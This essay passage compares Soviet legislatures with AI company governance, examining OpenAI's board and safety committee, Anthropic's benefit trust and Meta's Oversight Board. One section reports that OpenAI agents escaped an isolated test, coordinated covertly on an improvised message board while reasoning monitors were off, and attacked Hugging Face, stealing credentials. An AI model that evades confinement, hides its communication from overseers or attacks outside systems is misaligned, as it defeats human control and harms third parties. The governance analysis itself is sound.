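The Congress met from 25 May to 9 June 1989, and some 90 to 100 million people watched it on television. Deputies criticised the party and the state and questioned the army's killing of demonstrators in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, that April. Most deputies still voted for everything Gorbachev proposed, and the historian Yuri Afanasyev called them an "aggressively obedient" majority. On the last day, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov proposed a decree that would have ended the party's constitutional role and made the Congress the sole legislature of the Union, but the Congress did not vote on it.

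At first, the Congress had more influence through its televised debates than through its votes. The debates encouraged many people to take part in political rallies, of which there were about 400 a month across the country in 1989, twice as many as the year before. Savranskaya concludes that the Congress strengthened Gorbachev's programme in the short term but later became a platform for radical democrats.

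In February 1990, after mass demonstrations in Moscow, the Central Committee agreed to give up the party's guaranteed position. On 14 March the Congress amended Article 6, allowing other parties to compete for power legally. The same law created the office of president, and the Congress elected Gorbachev to it. The presidency gave him a base outside the party, but it also took some executive authority away from the Congress.

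The soviets of the republics went further. On 16 November 1988 Estonia's Supreme Soviet declared the republic sovereign and put its laws above those of the Union. The Presidium in Moscow annulled the changes ten days later. Lithuania, Latvia and Azerbaijan made similar declarations in 1989. All four assemblies had been elected under the old single-candidate system, but mass national movements were pressing them to act, and deputies had less reason to fear punishment than at any time since the 1920s.

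The republics' assemblies had shown small signs of independence before. In 1956 Azerbaijan's Supreme Soviet made Azerbaijani the republic's only official language without consulting Moscow. But the assemblies became much stronger in 1990, when most of them were chosen in contested elections. Lithuania's new deputies declared independence that March, and Russia's new deputies declared sovereignty in June.

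Sablin argues that these assemblies had an advantage over the central Congress because voters had elected them directly, while organisations had chosen a third of the Congress's members. The Congress also lacked a stable majority, and the division of powers between the Union, the republics and the party was unclear. In August 1991 Russia's government defeated an attempted coup by opponents of Gorbachev's reforms. According to Blinken OSA's *What Do Archives Reveal about the Birth of Democracy in Russia?*, the Congress voted to dissolve itself on 5 September, at Gorbachev's suggestion. The Soviet Union ended on 26 December.

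### Whether the surviving form made recovery possible

The old institutions helped the reformers. Gorbachev could present contested elections as a return to Lenin's soviets, which was easier to defend within the party than adopting a Western parliament. When he used "socialist pluralism" in the Politburo in 1987, one member objected that even the word "pluralism" was foreign. The institutions helped more directly in the republics, where national movements found legislatures already in place, with a constitutional claim to speak for a sovereign state.

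But the soviets had kept their form for decades without regaining power. When the Kronstadt rebels demanded freely elected soviets in 1921, the government sent troops against them. The party leadership started the change in the 1980s, and it used a new central institution, the Congress of People's Deputies. The Congress revived a model that Stalin had abolished in 1936, but with different election rules and much longer sessions for the legislature it elected. China, Cuba and North Korea also kept Soviet-style assemblies, but their ruling parties remained in control.

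New election rules seem to have been essential at the centre, where deputies chosen by the party had approved almost everything for fifty years. But the Estonian declaration of 1988 shows that deputies the party had selected under the old rules could turn against Moscow when a large public movement demanded it and the leadership was unwilling to use enough force to stop them.

The closest comparison to 1989 is the 1920s, when the party leadership also allowed freer elections to the soviets and voters used them to remove Communists. In 1929–30 the leaders responded by taking the vote away from more people and ordering new elections. Gorbachev accepted the 1989 results, and by the time his opponents tried to undo the reforms by force in 1991, elected governments in the republics could resist them.

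A body can also regain power after it has ceased to exist. When socialists revived the Petrograd soviet in February 1917, the city had been without one for more than eleven years, and they had only the memory of 1905 to work from.

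## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controls OpenAI fired the company's chief executive and agreed within five days to take him back. The board later gave its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the power to delay or halt model releases, and in 2025 two state attorneys general made that power a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested two delays, so it seems to have some real authority over releases. There is much less evidence that it has authority over what happens inside the company before a release.

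### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no seats on it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote. On paper, a majority of the board's six directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting investors.

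On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

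OpenAI's employees and Microsoft forced the reversal. The dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and investors pressed for Altman's return. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Late on 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats.

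Unlike the subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model, OpenAI's employees could threaten to refuse orders and work for someone else, because a rich company was ready to hire them all at once. The directors could have stayed in office, but the organisation might have had almost no staff left. Their legal right to dismiss the chief executive did not change that week.

The directors did win some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, released that month, the old board had acted within its discretion but quickly, without a full inquiry or any warning to those most affected. A board that had explained its reasons and lined up a successor might have held out longer, so the episode does not prove that no OpenAI board could ever dismiss Altman.

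WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety. In a May 2024 interview, Toner put more weight on Altman's withholding of information from the board, which she said had gone on for years. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the board was struggling to oversee the company well before the employees turned against it.

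### A safety committee with Altman, then without him

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products". Later that month the board created the SSC and gave it 90 days to recommend improvements. Altman was on the committee, so he helped review the safety practices of the company he ran.

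That September the board changed the committee's membership and powers. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left and that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. The committee, which had only been able to make recommendations, could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns.

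On paper, the committee gained power, the reverse of VTsIK's decline. But its new powers came from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, and a board can normally repeal its own resolutions. The powers therefore depended on the continued support of the other directors, including Altman.

### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

OpenAI's first plan for restructuring would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could intervene because state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so she represented everyone. After pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI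 announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, that carries the right to appoint the company's directors, so it does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake.

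The table below lists the main terms of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed the day before. Delaware's conditions are similar.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | Only the nonprofit's board appoints them, and it can remove them | The nonprofit could choose to give up its Class N shares |
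| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as safety and security issues |
| The SSC's approval | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The contract is not public |
| Model releases | The SSC can require precautions, up to halting a release that the risk thresholds would allow | How the committee learns that a precaution is needed |
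| The SSC's chair | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives its directors' regular information | Problems that staff never report to the company's directors |
| Staff and resources | The company supplies what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the last word in a disagreement | How much the nonprofit asks for |

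The agreement gave the committee's powers a firmer basis than the 2024 resolution did. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing those powers, cannot end the agreement without his consent, and has accepted that a San Francisco court will settle disputes, a protection no soviet had against the party.

The duty to consider only the mission could matter a great deal. Suppose a three-month delay would make a model safer but cost the company a billion dollars in sales. Directors of an ordinary company could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the loss to shareholders at all if they treat the delay as a safety decision.

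It is less clear when this duty applies. The agreement applies it to "safety and security issues", including everything SSC members decide in that role. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed this wording in November 2025. But until the committee is involved, the company's managers and directors judge for themselves whether a question concerns safety or is ordinary business. The 1918 constitution's exception for urgent measures had a similar weakness.

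Some critics also worry about the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The omission is weak evidence that the directors' legal duty has changed, because the California agreement ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation rather than its tax forms, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI.

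### The delays Kolter described

The best evidence that the committee has real authority is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, challenged its turn towards profit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements. Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, which caused delays too. He said that nobody had pushed back.

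Kolter was describing his own committee, and OpenAI, as a defendant, stood to gain from evidence that its safeguards worked. But he was testifying under oath, and the other side had good reason to look for contradictions. Not For Private Gain, which calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", accepts his testimony and counts OpenAI as compliant on this point.

The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. A committee that can hold up a release until it gets the data it wants has some control over what information it receives, at least in the final review. VTsIK could not hold up Sovnarkom's decrees in this way.

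Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be very different from a two-month delay that the company's managers opposed. Without those details, the two delays are weak evidence of how the committee would fare in a serious conflict with the company.

*OpenAI adds a well-known AI opponent to its board* (Syzov, September 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, describes the committee as having the final say on releases. It gives the example of Astra, a model that OpenAI had released the week before. The committee presumably let that release go ahead, but nobody has published its reasons.

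### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, though he warned that these numbers were only his subjective beliefs. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable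 behavior and results".

Christiano has continued to speak freely. On a podcast in November, he said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought fixing it would take months. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

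OpenAI's directors don't seem bound by anything like the discipline of a party fraction, or at least Christiano isn't. His appointment also gave the committee technical knowledge it could use to question what the company's staff tell it.

But a leadership can seat independent people without giving up control, as Sapronov hoped to do with non-party peasants in VTsIK. Christiano is in a better position than those peasants would have been, since he sits on the small committee that can halt releases. Still, it is unclear whether the committee could order a stop to work on training algorithms, which is a much larger step than delaying a release. The agreement gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", but the only drastic measure it mentions is halting a release.

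### Shared directors and missing staff

Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. This overlap matters most for the nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors. If removal takes a simple majority of six votes, at least four of the nine shared directors would have to vote for it, and replacing the whole company board would require those four to vote for their own removal.

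OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. Directors who attend the company's meetings do know more about its business than outsiders would. But, as in VTsIK, many of the overseers then share responsibility for the decisions they are meant to check.

The SSC has the same problem. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, the members named alongside Kolter in 2024, all sit on the company's board. If all three are still on the committee and only Christiano has joined since, they outnumber the other members three to two.

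Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which also buy OpenAI's products. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival with a possible stock market listing. These ties mean that most of the board had some interest in the commercial success of OpenAI or its industry, but they don't show that any director has put business ahead of safety.

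The SSC's members serve part-time, so their oversight depends heavily on their staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. When lawyers at the trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether it had staff for safety research, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

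Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. That may read too much into the answer, since the question was about research and a committee can oversee safety without doing its own research. The lack of any known oversight staff is more worrying. Without their own analysts, four or five busy people have to rely on the company's employees to tell them what is going wrong.

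Lack of money can hardly explain any shortage of committee staff. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing, puts its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Nearly all of this is a stake in the company and cannot be spent directly, but the nonprofit plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. The company must also lend it staff for free, and the nonprofit's board has the final say on how many it reasonably needs. If the committee lacks staff, either the board has not asked for them or the company has not honoured the agreement, and the nine directors who sit on both boards should be able to find out which.

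The committee may also have support that OpenAI has not announced. The Times reports that the nonprofit hired more people during 2026, and the services contract between the nonprofit and the company is not public.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. This was the most serious test so far of the arrangements the attorneys general had secured. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's reports, a conference presentation and press coverage.

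| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team notices such messages that month but does not grasp their significance. |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which happens to erase the message board. |
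| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and the agents find another way to communicate. |
| Over a weekend in July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face, steal credentials and copy private code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. It later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

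The committee's best-known power, over model releases, was of little use here because OpenAI had not released the models and nobody was proposing to. The important decisions were whether to stop the evaluation in June and whether to resume it three days after the crash. The committee's right to approve safety and security actions might have covered these decisions, depending on the wording of an unpublished contract and on whether anyone at the company saw restarting a test as a safety decision that needed approval.

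Kolter's right to information would not necessarily have helped either. As chair he receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive. If the staff treated the agents' messages as a technical nuisance and did not report them to the directors, he would not have learned of them through it. The committee could have asked its own questions, but it would have needed a reason to ask about message boards in a test environment. Rabkrin's inspectors had the same difficulty with their right to demand documents.

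OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. If the committee did not know, the company's reporting failed. If it knew and let the tests continue, it had the authority to stop them and misjudged the danger. A part-time board committee cannot be expected to approve every test, but two months of agents evading their confinement seems serious enough to report to it.

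The written safety procedures do not make the committee's role any clearer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, governs how the company assesses dangerous capabilities. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework does not mention the committee's power to halt a release and makes an internal staff group responsible for judging when a model has crossed a risk threshold. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the year since the restructuring, adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team just before the incident. If so, the committee lost one of the staff groups best placed to warn it.

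OpenAI responded in August by announcing that it was slowing the growth of some of its most advanced training runs while it improved safeguards and monitoring, and it promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In early September it released Astra, which it had judged might have "critical" cyber capabilities. At the start of that month the framework still set out no safeguards for models at that level, so OpenAI was working them out as it went. Nothing public shows whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the slowdown, approved the restart or set conditions for the release.

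On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their work could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff, particularly if they can report their findings directly to the committee.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on OpenAI's safety incidents. These inquiries may eventually show what the committee knew.

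### Commitments that fell due in late 2026

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty commitments in the agreements. It judged thirteen as met or presumably met, and three as possibly breached: the commitments to consider only the mission, to provide staff and resources, and to have a majority of independent directors on the company's board. Two others were not yet due.

One of those was the appointment of a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the late October deadline. This satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires only that there be two such directors. The California Department of Justice agreement requires "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. In *Our structure*, OpenAI likewise described an existing director who would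 "transition" off the company's board. Read strictly, that wording does not cover a newcomer like Christiano. But a newcomer with no history on the company's board is probably more independent of it, and *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to the company, treats the requirement as met.

The other was the company's first public report on its progress towards the mission. OpenAI agreed to publish one at least annually, which suggests the first was due by about the end of October 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked that the report explain when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had and what the company had told it before the Hugging Face attack. Those answers would settle several of the doubts about the committee, but a report only on charitable grants would not settle any.

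OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June it filed preliminary paperwork for a listing (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). In August OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

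A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new kinds of shares that can vote on directors, with a narrow exception that includes some acquisitions. The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the SSC's contract, will survive the listing.

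Even if they do, a public share price would make the financial cost of every delay visible. The directors are not allowed to consider that cost in safety decisions, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had. A listing would also give many employees easily sold shares, and in November 2023 the threat to a share sale gave employees one reason to oppose the board. The agreements prevent investors from appointing a new board, but employees could still threaten to leave, as they did then.

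## Anthropic's trust, Meta's Oversight Board, and the ethics boards of Google and Axon

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, but there is no public record of it opposing management, so outsiders cannot tell how much authority it has in practice. Meta's Oversight Board regularly overrules the company on individual posts, but it could not stop Meta from rewriting its content rules in January 2025. The outside ethics boards at Google and Axon, a maker of police equipment, could only give advice. Google closed its ethics board nine days after announcing it, and most of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for drones armed with Tasers.

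| Body | What it could formally do | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | No public conflict so far; the 2026 share offering changed the votes around it | The trust kept its board seats, and the founders gained a majority of most other votes |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Make binding rulings on posts and advise on policy | Meta's policy changes of January 2025 | The Board criticised the changes, and Meta kept the main ones |
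| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Advise | Employees' protest against one of its members in 2019 | Google closed the council before it met |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Advise | The Taser-drone plan of 2022 | Nine of twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the plan |

### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and the company set up the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, explains that a group of experts would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this power would grow as time passed and the company raised money, and the trustees would have no financial interest in the company.

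The trustees act through the trust's single share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, this share has no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders own another special share, Class F, through a jointly held company. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Investors who bought ordinary shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026 hold the remaining 49.9 percent.

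Anthropic's board has seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The trust elects four directors, and the founders can elect the other three without any other shareholder's support.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can object when the trustees nominate a "designated" director or dismiss that director without cause. The company's employees then vote on the question. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that the trust's control of most board seats makes this possible, because Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be independent.

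The trustees can fill three seats without anyone's approval, and so can the founders. If the two groups disagreed, the director in the designated seat would have the deciding vote, and the trustees could not be sure of choosing that director. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to overrule their overseers, whereas Anthropic's have a legal way to do it, though on a much narrower question. Employees know more about the company than most outside voters would, but they also work for the managers whom the designated director is supposed to oversee, so it is odd to give them this power.

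### What the founders' vote leaves to the trust

The founders' 50.1 percent does not let them dismiss the trust's directors. Under Delaware law the board appoints and removes the chief executive, so four directors acting together could dismiss Dario Amodei even if every founder objected. Like OpenAI's board, the directors would then risk the staff quitting.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, said the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The S-1 is the better authority, but both descriptions could be right if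 the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

This is a slow way to stop a dangerous model, because trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule management. The trustees do get some warning. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the charter then in force required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

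It is unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on a release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, found no clear answer in the prospectus. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed both. OpenAI's safety committee has a written power to halt a release, but Anthropic's is not known to have a comparable one.

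The two companies' directors also have different duties. OpenAI agreed that its directors would ignore shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions. Anthropic's directors must balance those interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Experts told the Associated Press that this gives the company wide leeway to judge for itself whether it is benefiting society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors would be safe from most shareholder lawsuits whether they delayed a model at great cost or released it because they decided that was better for humanity.

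### Who can change the trust's powers

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it allowed large enough majorities of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details.

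In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still not public. As loops pointed out, the company's charter required the trust's consent before anyone could convert its special share into ordinary stock. Any way of overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

Since the offering, several groups would normally have to agree to a change. Under Delaware law, the board and a majority of shareholders' votes must usually both approve an amendment to a company's charter. A class of shares also generally gets its own vote on changes that would harm its special rights. So the founders can block an amendment, but they need the board to pass one, and the trust elects most of the board. Stokel-Walker also concludes that changing the structure would be very difficult.

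On paper, the founders' majority ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders can also give it up ten years after the offering, 凤凰网 reports. After that, the trust continues until 85 percent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trustees decide to withdraw and the board approves. The threshold gives the trust strong protection, since holders of a little over 15 percent of the shares could block a vote to end it.

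The trust could therefore become much more powerful, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But arrangements meant to be temporary can last, as Sovnarkom's right to make laws did.

### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

No public record shows the trustees opposing Anthropic's management, over the share offering or anything else. This is only weak evidence that they are powerless. Trustees who advise in private and choose directors carefully might never need to oppose management publicly, and the founders may have picked a structure that the trustees liked. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

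The trust's use of its main power is easier to check. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 filled the last of its four seats. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed earlier, resigned in May, and his seat was still vacant in late October. The trust's appointees held a majority of the board for at most seven weeks before the company filed for its offering. From May they had three of the six occupied seats, and under the charter of early October the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees may have had good reasons for searching slowly, but while the seat was vacant the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to appoint.

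The trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms, after notifying the nominating committee. This gives management less power to dismiss them than the party had over Rabkrin's chiefs. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

Those trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board. By late October 2026 the trust had four members and a vacancy. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced in January, was no longer a member.

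None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic's filing lists it first among the areas of expertise trustees are meant to have. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with a governance background may be well suited to choosing directors, but they would probably depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

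### Meta's Oversight Board and the limits of a binding ruling

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review what the company lets people post. The Board began taking cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it after going through Meta's own process, and Meta can refer cases itself. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer publicly but can reject.

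The Board used both powers in a 2023 case from Cambodia. Prime Minister Hun Sen had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, and Meta refused.

Even a binding ruling can leave the main decision to Meta. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the company suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. The Board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date. It told Meta to decide on a proportionate penalty within six months, and Meta chose a two-year suspension.

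The Board's advice has had some effect. In early 2024 it let Meta leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden but called the company's rule on manipulated media incoherent. The rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. Two months later, Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content. By the end of 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. That count gives a small clarification the same weight as a major reform.

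In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,000 appeals. It can choose cases that raise wider issues, which gives it more control over its agenda than VTsIK had in 1919. But Meta supplies much of the Board's information. In 2021 the Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal.

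Meta funds the Board through a separate, irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back the money it puts in. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta selected the Board's first co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct but not for a ruling on a post. These rules protect members who annoy Meta, but they do not oblige the company to keep paying once the money runs out. The Board's long-term survival therefore depends on Meta's willingness to fund it.

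### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people, and cut back automated removal of less serious violations. Meta could have asked the Board for a formal advisory opinion first, but did not.

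The Board initially welcomed Meta's plan to revise fact-checking, but one of its co-chairs, the former Danish prime minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt, said she was very concerned about the new rules on hateful speech. In April, in its first decisions on the changes, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for giving the public no information about any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. It also made 17 recommendations, including that Meta study those effects and report on them.

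The Board could still make binding rulings on individual posts. In the same set of decisions, it ordered Meta to take down three posts that the company had left up from the previous summer's anti-immigrant riots in Britain. But the Board had never had authority over the general policy that applies to millions of other posts, so it did not lose that power in January 2025. The episode did show how little influence it had over a change that the company's leaders badly wanted.

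Meta has continued to use the Board since then. Meta made the main decision about user-written notes on its own, but in late 2025 it asked the Board for advice on which countries to leave out if it extended the notes beyond the United States. In January 2026 the Board took up its first case about Meta permanently disabling an account.

### Should AI companies copy it?

In 2026 members of the Board argued that AI companies should copy its model. These members have useful experience, but also an interest in showing that their institution succeeded. Their proposal is most convincing for disputes like Meta's. A chatbot company also bans users, refuses requests and decides when to allow sexual or violent material. An outside board could hear appeals about these decisions, publish its reasons and issue rulings that the company would have to follow.

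Meta's arrangement fits decisions about dangerous systems much less well. Meta can restore a post it should not have deleted, but a company cannot recall a model once anyone has downloaded its weights. A ruling may also come too late to repair the harm from a cyberattack. An appeals board usually acts after somebody complains, and outsiders can't complain about a test they have never heard of. An AI company would have to let the board examine models before release and make its rulings on them binding. Without both changes, the company would copy the part of Meta's arrangement that worked on individual posts but keep control of its own most important decisions.

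### Google closes its council

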